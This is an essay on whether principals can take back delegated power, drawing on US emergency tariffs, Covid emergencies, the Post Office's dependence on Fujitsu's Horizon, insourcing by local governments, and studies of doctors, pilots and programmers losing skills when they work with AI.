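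Until recently, presidents' own restraint seems to have done much to limit the abuse of emergency powers. Goitein (2025), in *The Dangers and Limits of Government by Emergency Rule*, finds surprisingly little abuse before 2019, apart from the routine use of emergency economic powers. The five declarations before then that did not use those powers all followed sudden events such as Hurricane Katrina. By Diamond's count, which excludes orders under the economic law, Trump issued roughly as many emergency orders in the first year of his second term as any recent predecessor did in a whole presidency. The count is crude, since it includes every order or proclamation containing the word "emergency". But Diamond also cites an energy emergency that Trump declared in January 2025 and used to keep coal plants open while his administration was trying to stop new wind farms.

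### The tariffs of 2025 and 2026

The US Constitution gives Congress the power to tax imports. In February 2025 Trump declared emergencies over drugs from Canada, Mexico and China, and in April he declared another over the trade deficit. He used these emergencies to impose tariffs under the International Emergency Economic Powers Act of 1977, or IEEPA, which lets a president regulate foreign commerce in an emergency but does not mention tariffs.

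The Senate voted that April to end the Canadian emergency. A letter from Senator Kaine's office explains that the 1976 act should then have brought the resolution to a vote in the House within 18 calendar days. Congress had created this deadline so that its leaders could not ignore an emergency, but a bare majority of the House suspended it. Roll Call (2025) reported that in March House Republicans had already added a line to the rule for a spending bill, under which no remaining day of the session would count as a calendar day for the emergencies declared in February. Reason (2026) describes two later rules that did the same for the emergency declared in April, the second until 31 January 2026.

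In February 2026 the House speaker, Mike Johnson, tried to extend the ban on votes until August. According to the Council on Foreign Relations (2026), three Republicans joined all the Democrats to defeat him. The next day the House voted 219 to 211 to end the Canadian emergency, with six Republicans in favour. Associated Press (2026) called the vote a largely symbolic rebuke. Overriding a veto would have required 287 votes if the same 430 members had voted.

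Nine days later the Supreme Court struck the tariffs down by a vote of six to three (Hickey, 2026, *Supreme Court Rules Against Trump's Emergency Power Tariffs*). It held that IEEPA gives the president no authority to impose tariffs (Congressional Research Service, 2026, *Supreme Court Rules Against Tariffs*). The businesses that sued, which included a maker of educational toys and a wine importer, were a fire alarm of the kind McCubbins and Schwartz described. They had a good reason to sue, since they stood to get their money back.

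The Court took the power back after Congress had failed to. But it ruled only on what the 1977 law allows. It did not end the emergencies themselves, and Trump renewed the one over the trade deficit on 24 March 2026.

Trump also turned to other laws. Within hours of the ruling, he imposed a 10% tariff under Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974, according to Anadolu's *Why Trump's temporary global tariffs are expiring and what comes next* (2026). That section allows tariffs of up to 15% for 150 days, and only Congress can extend them. The Procurement Lawyer's *IEEPA Tariffs Struck Down, Replacement Tariffs Expired* (2026) explains that in May the trade court held these tariffs unlawful too, but an appeals court suspended the decision. The tariffs expired on 24 July, as the law required. Law360's *US To Impose Widespread Tariffs As Temporary Duties Expire* reported that new tariffs of 10% and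 12.5% on most imports would take effect the same day.

The new tariffs are based on Section 301 of the same act, which concerns unfair trade practices. In late November 2026 the administration proposed more Section 301 tariffs, including a 20% rate for China, according to News India Times' *Trump proposes new tariffs on China, Europe, India and other trade partners* (2026).

The ruling did reduce tariff revenue and the president's power to change rates quickly. Associated Press' *Trump administration races the clock to rebuild US tariff wall* reports that monthly tariff revenue fell from $31.4 billion in October 2025 to $22 billion in March 2026. By June the government was refunding $25.6 billion more than it collected. Under Section 301, officials have to investigate, take comments and hold hearings before they set or change a rate, so Trump can no longer change tariffs overnight. The section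 sets no maximum rate, and its tariffs expire after four years unless he or a successor renews them. Mondaq's *Tariff Recovery Litigation* (2026) reports that importers are challenging these tariffs in court as well.

The Court narrowed the president's powers, but Congress regained little because it had delegated much the same decision in several laws. Congress may not want the decision back. A trade lawyer quoted by News India Times thinks it has been willing to leave such choices to presidents because they are politically damaging, and he does not expect the new Congress to act differently.

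The *Article One Act* (2026), a bill published by Representative Roy's office, would end every emergency after 30 days unless Congress passed a law approving it. A president would need a majority in both houses to continue an emergency beyond that.

### Covid-19 and the ratchet thesis

The economic historian Robert Higgs argued in *Crisis and Leviathan* (1987) that governments grow in a crisis and only partly shrink afterwards. By then agencies and their clients have an interest in the new programmes, courts have approved them, and voters have got used to them. American employers still withhold income tax from wages, a practice that began in 1943 to help pay for the Second World War.

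Some emergency powers do end. The United States dropped rationing and most price controls within about two years of winning the Second World War. In 2003, the legal scholars Eric Posner and Adrian Vermeule objected that supporters of the ratchet thesis had not convincingly explained why emergency powers would accumulate. A power may also outlast a crisis because people found it useful, in which case its survival is not a failure to take it back.

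Covid-19 is an unusually good test because so many governments took emergency powers for the same reason at about the same time. The International Center for Not-for-Profit Law counted 112 countries with emergency declarations, somewhat more than half the world's countries. The count excludes some severe lockdowns, such as the British ones, which ministers imposed under ordinary public health law.

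Most governments set a short term and then renewed it, so the number of emergencies that ended on time depends on which end date one uses. Spain's first state of alarm was supposed to last 15 days, but parliament extended it six times and it lasted 14 weeks. Italy declared a six-month emergency in January 2020 and ended it in March 2022, after its government had issued a special decree to get past the legal maximum of two years. Germany's parliament let its declaration lapse in November 2021, even though infections were rising steeply. Few of the longer emergencies ended by the date first announced, but nearly all were over by the middle of 2023.

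Some emergency powers from the pandemic became ordinary law, though many of these were mundane. Most temporary parts of Britain's Coronavirus Act expired after two years, but Parliament kept remote court hearings and let women in England and Wales continue taking early abortion pills at home. France set a more worrying example before the pandemic. Its parliament ended the state of emergency that followed the 2015 terrorist attacks only after writing milder versions of several police powers into permanent law.

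Some US state legislatures took back more power than they had delegated. Kaiser Health News found in 2021 that at least 26 states had passed laws permanently weakening public health powers. Pennsylvania's voters amended their constitution that May so that a governor's emergency ends after 21 days unless the legislature extends it. The legislature can also end an emergency sooner by simple majority, without the governor's signature, which is roughly the power that Congress lost in *Chadha*. It ended the Covid emergency within a month of the amendment.

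But Covid may have been an easy case. Lockdowns were expensive and increasingly unpopular, so most leaders had their own reasons to lift them. An American president, by contrast, can renew a sanctions emergency with almost no effort or political risk, and those emergencies last for decades.

Magnus Lundgren and colleagues studied emergency declarations around the world in 2020 and found that governments were more likely to declare an emergency when many of their neighbours had. Weak democracies that had prepared poorly for a pandemic were considerably more likely to declare one than dictatorships or strong, well-prepared democracies. Because these findings are about declaring emergencies, they are little help in understanding which governments give up the powers afterwards.

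The economists Christian Bjørnskov and Stefan Voigt found that basic rights suffered more after a natural disaster in countries where declaring an emergency was easier. Disasters of the same severity also killed more people where the constitution gave the executive greater advantages in an emergency. They think the most likely explanation is that governments use disasters as a pretext for gaining power. But countries with such constitutions may differ in other ways that affect deaths and rights, so the constitutional rules may not be the cause.

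Hungary is the clearest case of a government keeping emergency powers it gained during Covid. In March 2020 its parliament, where the governing party held two-thirds of the seats, let the government rule by decree with no end date. The same law permanently widened the crime of spreading false information in an emergency. Parliament withdrew the decree powers that June, but the government declared a new Covid emergency in the autumn. In May 2022, days before that one ended, it declared another over the war in Ukraine, having just amended the constitution to allow this. Parliament was still extending the Ukraine emergency in 2025. It had the formal powers to stop this, but the governing party controlled it.

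## Governments that brought outsourced work back in house

Hungary's governing party could have ended the emergency but preferred to keep it. Governments that outsource services to private companies are a better test of whether a principal can take work back, because many of them have wanted to. They also have the legal right, since a contract ends on a known date and the government can decline to renew it. If a government wants to take the work back but can't, the likely reasons are the cost of switching and a lack of people who know the work.

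### How a purchase turns into dependence

In the 1970s and 1980s the American economist Oliver Williamson explained how a buyer with many possible suppliers can end up with only one. He stressed asset specificity, which is the extent to which an investment loses value if its owner uses it for another purpose or customer. A delivery van has low specificity because any shop can use it. Software written for one customer's accounts has high specificity, and so does the knowledge of staff who have spent ten years learning that customer's procedures.

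Suppose five firms each offer to process a city's parking fines for £10 million a year. The winner spends the first year adapting its software and learning the city's rules. When the three-year contract ends, any rival would have to spend £6 million to catch up, so it would have to charge about £12 million a year over the next three years. The existing supplier still has costs of £10 million a year, but it can charge almost £12 million without losing the contract. Williamson called this change from many bidders to one the "fundamental transformation".

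His main example was cable television in Oakland, California. The city awarded a franchise in 1970 to the company that offered the lowest price. The company then fell behind schedule and asked for easier terms, and the city renegotiated instead of replacing it.

The supplier may also depend on the buyer, since its specialized software is worth little to anyone else. If the city owns the software and records, and the staff would move to a new supplier, a rival can start with almost the same advantages as the old one. A contract's exit terms can settle ownership and staff transfers in advance.

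### English and French tax farmers

In early modern Europe, many rulers sold the right to collect a tax to a private "tax farmer", who paid a fixed rent and kept whatever else he collected. Johnson and Koyama (2014), in *Tax farming and the origins of state capacity in England and France*, explain that this made sense because customs, weights and local privileges varied so much that a collector needed local knowledge, and because an auction tended to find the person who could collect most cheaply.

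England auctioned the right to collect customs from 1568. Kings also wanted loans from the collectors, and a single collector had little protection against a king who borrowed from him, refused to repay and leased the tax to someone else. A syndicate that controlled the whole tax could protect itself by cutting off credit. In 1604 James I therefore combined the main customs into one Great Farm, run by a group of financiers who lent him money against future rent.

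In Johnson and Koyama's model, the crown and the syndicate share the gain from having the syndicate collect taxes instead of the crown's own officials. Suppose, for illustration, that the syndicate could collect 100 a year, the officials could collect 60, and the gain is split equally. The crown would get 80 and the syndicate 20. If the crown standardised its taxes and measures until its officials could collect 90, it would get 95 and the syndicate 5. The crown would then lose only 5 a year by replacing the syndicate with its officials, instead of 20.

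Using a syndicate therefore gave a ruler a reason to standardise, and standardising gradually made the syndicate unnecessary. England cancelled the customs contract in 1671 and the excise contract in 1683, and put salaried commissioners in charge. On this account, the state made up for knowing less than the collectors mainly by simplifying the system until it needed less of their knowledge.

The English did not plan the end of customs farming very carefully. Historians attribute it partly to a quarrel between a minister and the head of the syndicate, and through the 1670s other ministers tried to negotiate a new contract because they still wanted the syndicate's loans. After 1688 the state could borrow on a large scale with Parliament's backing, so it no longer needed tax farmers for credit.

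France also tried to end tax farming. After 1716 the Scottish financier John Law set up direct collection and appointed thirty of the tax farmers to run it. His wider financial scheme collapsed in 1720, and by 1723 the farmers' company was managing the taxes again because nobody else seemed competent. In October 1783 a finance minister cancelled the company's lease. Investors who held 30 million livres of its notes demanded repayment, and the company warned Louis XVI that its default would ruin his credit. He dismissed the minister and restored the lease within days. The revolutionaries abolished the company in 1790 and executed 28 of the farmers in 1794.

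The king had the right to end the lease but could not afford to use it, since his tax collector was also one of his main lenders. A comparison of two countries cannot prove that standardisation made the difference, particularly as England was more uniform from the start. *Optimal Rent Extraction in Pre-Industrial England and France* (2005) offers a different theory of the change, based on the costs of auctions and of direct collection. It also reports that England's public finances improved dramatically after the state took over tax collection.

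### Paris water, probation and the railways

Paris took back its water supply in about two years. Since 1985 two private companies, now known as Veolia and Suez, had distributed the city's water, one on each side of the Seine. The mayor, Bertrand Delanoë, let their contracts expire at the end of 2009, so the city owed no compensation for early termination. A public utility, Eau de Paris, took over distribution on 1 January 2010. By the city's own figures, it saved about €35 million in the first year, and the utility cut its price by 8% in 2011. Some of the saving was profit that the city no longer paid to the companies.

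Paris was unusually well placed to take back its water service. It owned the pipes, and a company in which it held 70% had produced the water since 1987, so it already employed people who understood the system. The distributors' staff also transferred to the new utility. In Williamson's terms, the assets were highly specific, because water mains in Paris can't be used in another city, but the principal, Paris, already owned them.

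Probation in England and Wales was more expensive to take back. In 2014 the government split the service, keeping high-risk offenders under public supervision and giving the rest to 21 regional companies. The companies earned less than they had expected, and inspectors found much of their supervision poor. In 2018 the government decided to end the contracts early. The National Audit Office estimated in 2019 that the Ministry of Justice would pay at least £467 million more than the original contracts required. The public service took over the companies' supervision of offenders in Wales in December 2019 and in England in June 2021.

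The state still had people who could do the work, because about 7,000 staff moved across from the companies and other providers, and the public service had never stopped supervising offenders itself. But the reunited service has performed badly. The National Audit Office reported in 2025 that it had met about a quarter of its targets in the previous financial year, down from half in 2021–22. This shows that a government can regain authority over a service without improving it, but it is weak evidence that the companies would have done better, because the service was short of experienced officers and had to deal with the early release of prisoners.

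British passenger rail is a simpler case. A law passed in November 2024 lets the government take over each operator in England as its contract ends, again mostly without compensation. South Western Railway was the first, in May 2025, followed by c2c in July and Greater Anglia in October. The government expects to finish by the end of 2027 and to save up to £150 million a year in fees to private operators.

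Britain's private train companies had few assets that the government would have to buy. The state already owned the track, leasing companies own most of the trains, and drivers stay with the service when the operator changes. The government also had its own company for taking over failed franchises, and had run trains on the East Coast main line from 2009 to 2015 before returning them to private operators and taking them back in 2018. The results of the 2025 transfers are hard to judge so soon, but Northern, which has been in public hands since 2020, was still cancelling an unusually high number of trains in 2024.

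### The Post Office and Horizon

The state-owned British Post Office has spent years trying to stop using Horizon, the software that handles sales and accounts at branches run by self-employed subpostmasters. Computer Weekly's *Fujitsu staff apply for voluntary redundancy in droves as morale plummets* reports that the Post Office signed the first contract in 1999 with ICL, whose majority owner was the Japanese firm Fujitsu. The data company Tussell estimates the contract's lifetime cost at £2.48 billion, including just under £600 million in extensions.

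Faults in Horizon made money appear to be missing from branch accounts. The Post Office accepted the system's figures and prosecuted hundreds of subpostmasters. Including cases brought by other prosecutors, more than 900 faced wrongful prosecution. The subpostmasters were a fire alarm in McCubbins and Schwartz's sense, since they noticed the harm and complained for years. But a complaint helps only if the principal can tell whether it is justified, and the Post Office trusted its supplier's data over the word of the people who used the system.

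The Post Office has had legal opportunities to leave, because the contract has repeatedly approached its end. It has extended the contract each time, including these four recent extensions:

| New end date | Reported price | What the Post Office needed time for |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | £42.5 million | Modernising Horizon and preparing to leave |
| March 2025 | £36 million | Moving services to an in-house replacement |
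| March 2026 | £40.8 million | Finding another solution after trouble with the replacement |
| March 2027 | £41 million, excluding VAT | Hiring another company to run Horizon |

More than twenty years after the first contract, the Post Office still needed Fujitsu's cooperation to replace the company, partly because the system relied on Fujitsu's intellectual property. In a 2021 notice changing the contract, the Post Office arranged for access to some of this property so that it could modernise the system and eventually leave Fujitsu. It also asked Fujitsu to help transfer the work to a new supplier.

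The Post Office first tried to replace Horizon by building its own system, New Branch IT (NBIT). Asian Trader's *Post Office renews Fujitsu deal; Scandal's oldest victim slams 'paltry' compensation* reports that the Post Office had expected to finish by March 2024 at an initial cost of £200 million, but that delays raised the possible cost to as much as £2 billion. Meanwhile, Horizon's old data centres had to keep working. The Stack questioned what £36 million of work could achieve on a system that the Post Office hoped to leave in 16 months, but Horizon was still in use long afterwards. The next year's extension of the Fujitsu contract cost £40.8 million, according to Asian Trader's *Post Office Horizon scandal victims criticise £40M Fujitsu contract extension*.

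Before the Post Office abandoned its in-house NBIT system, it was already preparing for a long wait to replace Horizon. PublicTechnology's *Post Office to issue 2026 tenders for 120m Horizon deals* (2024) describes plans for three new contracts to support Horizon's data centres, networks and software. The Post Office later decided to buy a replacement instead of building one. TechRadar's *Post Office confirms end of in-house NBIT system* puts the cost of the new plan at £492 million, with £322.8 million for a company to run Horizon and £169.2 million for new branch software.

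NBIT's failure is poor evidence that organisations cannot relearn lost skills, because the Post Office had never built a system like Horizon. It was trying to learn a new skill on a system that thousands of branches would rely on from the first day.

The latest extension shows how few choices a principal has once a deadline arrives. The Post Office said in a notice that it needed another year with Fujitsu because it was still choosing a company to take over Horizon. In a reply to a freedom of information request, it said the extension cost £41 million, excluding VAT. The replacement plan costs £410 million on the same basis. The Post Office would have to pay somebody to run Horizon anyway, so most of the £41 million is not a switching cost. Still, at each extension, another year with Fujitsu looked cheap compared with the whole replacement project, and closing the branches was not realistic.

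In May 2026 the Post Office chose the consultancy Accenture to run Horizon and the American firm OneView Commerce to supply the software that will replace it. Computer Weekly's *Post Office delays signing Horizon replacement for third time* reports that the OneView signing slipped from 3 June to 8 July at the earliest. OneView Commerce (2026) announced on 24 August that it had signed. The software will arrive in phases, but the company gave no completion date and was still working on detailed timelines.

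Fujitsu's contract now runs to 31 March 2027. In November 2025, BBC's *Post Office Horizon IT contract extended for another year* cited sources who thought Fujitsu might stay until 2028 while the new supplier took over. Horizon will remain in use after Fujitsu leaves, until OneView's software can replace it. The Post Office will then have replaced both the supplier that runs Horizon and Horizon itself without bringing the work in house.

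The new software should be less specific to the Post Office, because OneView is adapting a standard product, whereas the Post Office had always insisted on custom software. This resembles the English crown's standardisation of its taxes, since more suppliers can support a standard product than a unique one. But the contract lasts at least ten years, and by the end OneView's staff will know a great deal about the Post Office that a rival doesn't.

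Fujitsu could also lose the knowledge needed for the handover. Computer Weekly found that 470 of its British staff had applied for voluntary redundancy, against a target of 425. It is unclear how many of them worked on Horizon, and Fujitsu may refuse some of the applications.

The Police National Computer is another system like Horizon. Clubic's *Le Royaume-Uni paie 9,5 millions de livres pour maintenir un système* describes it as a British criminal records database that dates from 1974 and runs on a Fujitsu mainframe. The government began a project to replace it in 2016 and meant to finish by 2020. The new system now works, but police forces are still moving to it, so the government pays for both. When the government looked for companies to maintain the old system from April 2026, none responded, and it gave Fujitsu another year for £9.5 million. It expects to switch the old database off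 in late 2027 or early 2028.

Public anger has not ended the government's wider dependence on Fujitsu either. LBC's *Fujitsu allowed to bid for Government contracts despite Horizon fallout* reports that the company voluntarily paused bids for new government customers but still seeks extensions and new contracts with existing ones, including one worth £61 million for processing tax returns. The pause therefore doesn't affect existing customers, who would find it hardest to switch.

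### How often local governments take services back

Surveys of American local governments give a better idea of what usually happens than Paris and Horizon, which are famous partly because one went so well and the other so badly. The planning scholar Mildred Warner and her colleague Amir Hefetz compared how the same governments delivered dozens of services, from refuse collection to legal work, in successive surveys by the International City/County Management Association (ICMA).

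Warner and Hefetz, in *Insourcing and outsourcing*, found that between 2002 and 2007 governments took services back about as often as they contracted new ones out. For 2007 to 2012, Warner (2017) reports that public employees provided 49% of services throughout and outside providers 30%, while governments outsourced another 11% and brought 10% back in house. Outside providers therefore started with about 40% of services, and governments took back a quarter of those within five years.

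The true rate may be lower. The surveys did not ask directly about reversals, so the researchers had to compare answers given five years apart. If a new official interpreted a question differently, the comparison could show a reversal that never happened. ICMA separately found that 18% of local governments had brought services back in house. This is compatible with Warner's 10%, because the ICMA figure counts governments and hers counts services.

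The most common reason governments took work back was unsatisfactory quality, followed by insufficient savings. They took work back from for-profit firms about twice as often as from other local governments. Governments were also more likely to take work back if they were large, had professional managers and had more capacity of their own. This fits the idea that a principal needs some competence to leave an agent, but large governments also contract out more services, so they have more to take back.

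Many of these services are probably easier to take back in house than a national computer system. A town unhappy with its street cleaners can hire its own staff and lease vehicles, and if the first month goes badly, the streets will be dirty. An equally bad month at the Post Office could stop people from collecting their pensions.

Campaigners for public ownership publish larger totals. The Transnational Institute, a research and advocacy organisation, counted more than 1,400 cases between 2000 and 2019 in which local authorities took services back or set up new public ones. These cases show that such changes happen in many countries, but we can't calculate a rate from them because the institute did not count the contracts that authorities renewed or the services they newly outsourced.

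### Regulators, courts and central banks

Governments also delegate to public bodies that they do not control day to day, such as central banks and regulators. In *Reversing delegation?*, Thatcher, Stone Sweet and Rangoni (2022) introduce a set of studies of such bodies in Europe, Africa and Latin America. They ask whether politicians who attack an institution's legitimacy go on to reduce its formal powers or tighten the formal controls over it. They chose institutions that had faced strong opposition because such changes seemed most likely there.

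Researchers found that governments took back some delegated powers, but few of these changes were both large and lasting. European governments moved some powers over prices from regulators back to ministries, often to avoid unpopular increases or protect a national company. Many of these changes were temporary or later reversed. The five largest European countries abolished no independent regulator outright, although they merged some into new agencies, usually with more powers. In Latin America, several governments made their central banks finance deficits, but many others made theirs more independent.

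Politicians often used the controls they already had. The United States blocked appointments to the World Trade Organization's Appellate Body until it could no longer hear appeals in trade disputes. European governments objected to some of the bank rules set by the Basel Committee, an international group of regulators, and did not fully comply with them. Thatcher and colleagues call such methods "de facto de-delegation" when they stop an institution from using its powers.

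These methods give a principal only part of what it might want. Blocking appointments can stop a court from ruling against a country, but it cannot make the court rule in that country's favour. Any government that controls the appointments can block them, whereas changing a treaty may require every member to agree.

Thatcher and colleagues leave open whether politicians are unable to take powers back or prefer to restrain these institutions in other ways. The answer probably differs between institutions. Members of an international court usually need unanimous agreement to reduce its powers, so its survival is weak evidence that most of them are satisfied with it. But a single country can often withdraw on its own, as some have tried to do from human rights courts.

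National regulators are better evidence that governments are satisfied with delegation, because a parliamentary majority can normally change a regulator's powers by passing a law. Governments are not completely free to do this, since European Union rules require independent regulators in some industries and the European Commission has sometimes defended them. But governments also chose to give regulators new powers, which they would be unlikely to have done if they simply wanted to be rid of them. A minister who blames a regulator for higher energy bills may still prefer not to set prices herself.

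The Post Office's case is different because it said it wanted to leave Fujitsu, spent heavily on a replacement, and still had to renew. This is evidence that it could not leave, at least in those years. Public criticism alone is much weaker evidence, since politicians can gain votes by attacking an institution they don't intend to replace. Voters may also want the power back even when their representatives are content to leave it where it is.

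## Whether lost skills can be rebuilt

Unlike the Post Office, which had never built a system like Horizon, many principals once had the skill they now lack. Whether they can get it back depends partly on how they lost it. A pilot who lets the autopilot fly for years may get rusty and need practice. A programmer who has always worked with an AI assistant, by contrast, may never have learned to find mistakes in code and would need teaching. If the people who know how to make a material retire without writing the method down, their factory may have to work it out again.

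### Trained people who get rusty

When doctors use a camera to look for growths in the bowel, AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied whether doctors' own detection changed after hospitals introduced this software. According to the review *Augmentation or erosion?*, they compared examinations done without AI at four Polish centres in the three months before the software arrived and the three months after. The 19 experienced doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 examinations before and 22.4% of 648 after.

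That is a loss of about a fifth within three months. But this was a before-and-after comparison in one country, so a change in the patients, the season or a longer trend could explain part of the loss.

Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, found no such loss. They followed 13 Norwegian doctors through 5,013 examinations before they had the AI software, while they used it, and after the researchers removed it. The inexperienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 31.9% of examinations before, 39.5% with the software and 36.3% afterwards. The experienced doctors' rates were 28.3%, 26.7% and 27.2%. Neither group's unassisted rate changed significantly.

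Timing may explain the difference. The Polish doctors were still using AI on other patients during the months when their unassisted work got worse, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. Pedersen and colleagues therefore suggest that the loss may fade once the AI is gone, which would make it easier to take work back.

Their trial supports this only weakly, though. The software gave the experienced Norwegians no measurable help, so they may never have relied on it. Their results are also compatible with a fall from 28% to about 23%, nearly as large as the Polish one. The inexperienced doctors had on average 17 more months of practice by the last phase, which could have hidden a loss of skill.

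The skills used in a job also seem to fade at different rates. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. The pilots could still handle the aircraft fairly well by hand, although only two ever practised with all the automatic aids off. They did much worse at navigating without the flight computer, and only one completed the whole exercise without a significant error. Some missed the point at which they should have abandoned the landing, and three descended below the minimum safe altitude.

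Casner and colleagues had no earlier test of the same pilots, so they could not measure how much skill the pilots had lost. A 1971 experiment gives a better idea of how quickly skills fade. Researchers trained pilots to a good standard, stopped them from flying for four months, and then tested them again. The pilots' hand-eye skills had held up well, but their memory for procedures and their ability to keep track of the flight had deteriorated significantly.

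None of these studies measured how much practice it takes to recover a lost skill. Casner and colleagues recommend more practice, but the pilots who had practised with puzzling instrument readings at their airlines handled instrument failures no better than the others. The researchers suspect that airlines drill only a few familiar failures. If so, an insurer that wants its staff to be ready to take over from an AI system should have them practise settling unfamiliar claims as well as standard ones.

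### Beginners who never learn

Shen and Tamkin (2026), in *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with a Python library that none of them had used before. Half had access to an AI assistant that could write the full solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group did not finish the tasks significantly faster, and scored 4.15 points lower out of 27 on the quiz (about 15 percentage points). The paper gives the gap as 17%, and Anthropic, where Tamkin works, reports average scores of 50% for the AI group and 67% for the other. In a pilot with 20 people, the AI group was faster but again learned less.

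Shen and Tamkin watched recordings of the AI group and sorted most of its members by how they had used the assistant.

| What participants did | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Let the AI write all the code | 4 | 39% | 19.5 minutes |
| Began with questions, then let the AI write the code | 4 | 35% | 22 minutes |
| Kept asking the AI to fix or check their code | 4 | 24% | 31 minutes |
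| Asked only about concepts | 7 | 65% | 22 minutes |
| Asked for code together with explanations | 3 | 68% | 24 minutes |
| Let the AI write the code, then asked about it | 2 | 86% | 24 minutes |

Participants who used the AI in the last three ways learned about as much as people without AI, or more. But the groups were tiny, and participants chose their own approach, so those who asked for explanations may have been more curious people who would have learned more anyway.

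Other experiments have had broadly similar results. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) reports that controlled studies repeatedly find that people perform better while using AI, but that their later ability without it is unchanged or reduced, depending on how they use it. The paper adds that this does not prove AI is eroding learning across whole workforces, because nobody measures learning on that scale.

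Shen and Tamkin gave the quiz right after the tasks, so they did not test whether the AI group could learn the library later. Most of that group probably could, since they already knew Python and the library has a manual. Getting people to practise without AI may be harder. In two earlier pilots on another recruitment site, 35% and then about 25% of the participants who were supposed to work without AI used it anyway, the second time despite explicit warnings.

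A beginner can usually learn a skill if someone who has it is left to teach her. If an insurer's new claims handlers all learn by approving what an automated system proposes, the company will be short of teachers once the older handlers retire.

### Knowledge that leaves with the staff

Fogbank is the code name of a secret material in some American nuclear warheads. In 2000 the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which maintains the warheads, planned to make it again in order to refurbish the W76, a submarine-missile warhead. Congress's auditor, GAO, reported in March 2009 that this was difficult because the people who made Fogbank in the 1980s had kept few records, and almost all of them had since retired or left. The NNSA had also dismantled the factory, apart from a small pilot plant.

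The NNSA planned to open a new factory in March 2005 and spend two years relearning the process. The factory opened about a year late, and in March 2007 the NNSA found problems with the final batches. The first refurbished warhead was delayed from September 2007 to September 2008. These problems added $69 million to the planned cost: $22 million to fix production, $23 million to develop a substitute and $24 million to keep the warhead assembly plant ready during the delay. The often-quoted figure of $92 million counts the substitute twice.

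The knowledge came partly from surviving records. Staff used them to reconstruct the old process, but their Fogbank was too pure to work, according to The War Zone's *Fogbank Is Mysterious Material Used In Nukes That's So Secret*, which draws on a journal from the Los Alamos weapons laboratory. The original contained an impurity that turned out to be essential, and staff had to change the process to put it back. The old method had evidently depended on something the new staff did not learn from the records.

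GAO blamed management for much of the delay. The NNSA could have relearned part of the process on a small scale at the pilot plant, but it stopped paying for work there in 2003 and resumed only in 2004. It had also put off work on a substitute because it was confident it could make Fogbank again. The agency's own review of an earlier warhead programme had warned against assuming that it could repeat a task because it had succeeded before. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation argued that poor planning mattered at least as much as the shortage of trained staff. The Center also noted that the NNSA said it had made Fogbank successfully since spring 2008, almost two decades after the original factory closed.

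Another of the NNSA's efforts failed. The agency no longer made a plastic it needed for the B61 bomb, and its attempt to develop a better one added $11 million to the cost without producing a usable material. The military then dropped the requirement that had ruled out the old plastic. The NNSA took what it needed from dismantled bombs and finished the B61s on schedule, without regaining the ability to make the plastic.

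Britain had a similar problem with submarine design. It ordered its Astute-class nuclear submarines in 1997, long after its engineers had designed the previous class. Many of those engineers had left, and the Ministry of Defence had passed much of its own responsibility for the design to the contractor. Both sides badly underestimated what these changes would cost. By 2009, the first three submarines were forecast to cost roughly £1.35 billion more than approved, an overrun of about half. The first entered service in 2010, about five years late. The lost skill was only one of several causes of the overrun.

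Much of the help came from abroad. In 2003 the government and the contractor, BAE Systems, agreed to put more money into the project and brought in experienced staff from Electric Boat, an American submarine builder. The ministry later commissioned RAND's *Learning from Experience, Volume III* to help managers of future submarine projects avoid the same mistakes.

The US Navy also worried about losing the skill of designing nuclear submarines. In 2005 it faced, for the first time, several years without a new class to design, and it asked RAND to compare ways of managing the gap. If Electric Boat's designers had dispersed before 2003, Britain would have had far fewer people to ask for help.

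The US Navy's return to navigation by the stars was much easier. The Naval Academy had dropped the subject by 2006 because satellite navigation was more accurate and simpler to use. It brought the subject back in 2015, partly because an enemy might jam or hack the satellites. The Merchant Marine Academy had never stopped teaching it, so the navy could use its instructors and materials. The new course began with only about three hours of lessons, which probably cost very little but would not have made anyone an expert.

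### When people never had the skill

In all three cases, people were trying to reach a standard that others had already met. The NNSA knew that Fogbank could be made and could tell from its specification that the purer version was wrong. Britain could hire people who were still designing submarines. Congress staffed its Budget Office quickly for much the same reason. Firms that rehire staff after trying AI also depend on finding people who can still do the job.

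These sources could run out if everyone delegates at once. If all ten insurers in the earlier example gave their claims to AI systems, none could hire handlers from another, and each might have to work from old manuals, much as the NNSA worked from old records.

An AI system may also do some work better than any person ever has. Suppose the insurer's system compares millions of past cases to predict which claimants will sue. Even if the insurer rehired every handler it ever had, their predictions would be worse than the system's. Rebuilding the skill would only restore the old human standard.

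This changes the late case in the earlier cost test. In that case, the gap between the agent and the staff had grown from 2 a year to 12, and staff who relearned everything in two years brought it back to 2, for a net gain of 20 over five years. That gain assumes the whole increase in the gap came from lost skill. If half of it came from improvements in the agent, relearning would reduce the gap only to 7. The insurer would then lose 2 a year for two years and gain 3 a year for three, a net gain of 5, so taking the work back would be worthwhile only if the switching cost were below 5 rather than 20.

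People can surpass the old human standard by learning from a better agent. Professional Go players seem to have improved after they began studying programs that could beat them. But they still lose to those programs, so learning from an AI system may narrow the gap without closing it.

### Judging work without being able to do it

A principal who cannot match the agent might still be able to judge its work, since judging work is sometimes much easier than doing it. Anyone can see that a locksmith has opened a safe. But a weak chess player who can see who won a game may not know which move lost it.

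Whether people who have lost a skill can still catch a system's mistakes also depends on the kind of mistake. When software marks a spot in the bowel, a doctor can look at it again and send tissue to a laboratory. To find a growth the software missed, she has to search the bowel herself, a skill she may have lost. Similarly, an insurer can check a claim its system flagged as suspicious, but to find the frauds the system missed, somebody has to go through the claims it approved.

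The pilots in Casner and colleagues' study were better at noticing a problem than at working out what it was. The researchers secretly disabled the warning system and gave each pilot three instrument failures. The pilots remarked that something was wrong in 47 of the 48 cases but diagnosed the fault in only 37. When the altimeter failed, all 16 pilots noticed a problem, but 12 strayed from their assigned altitude. Someone who can only notice problems may be able to stop an AI system or call for help, but will struggle to decide what to do instead.

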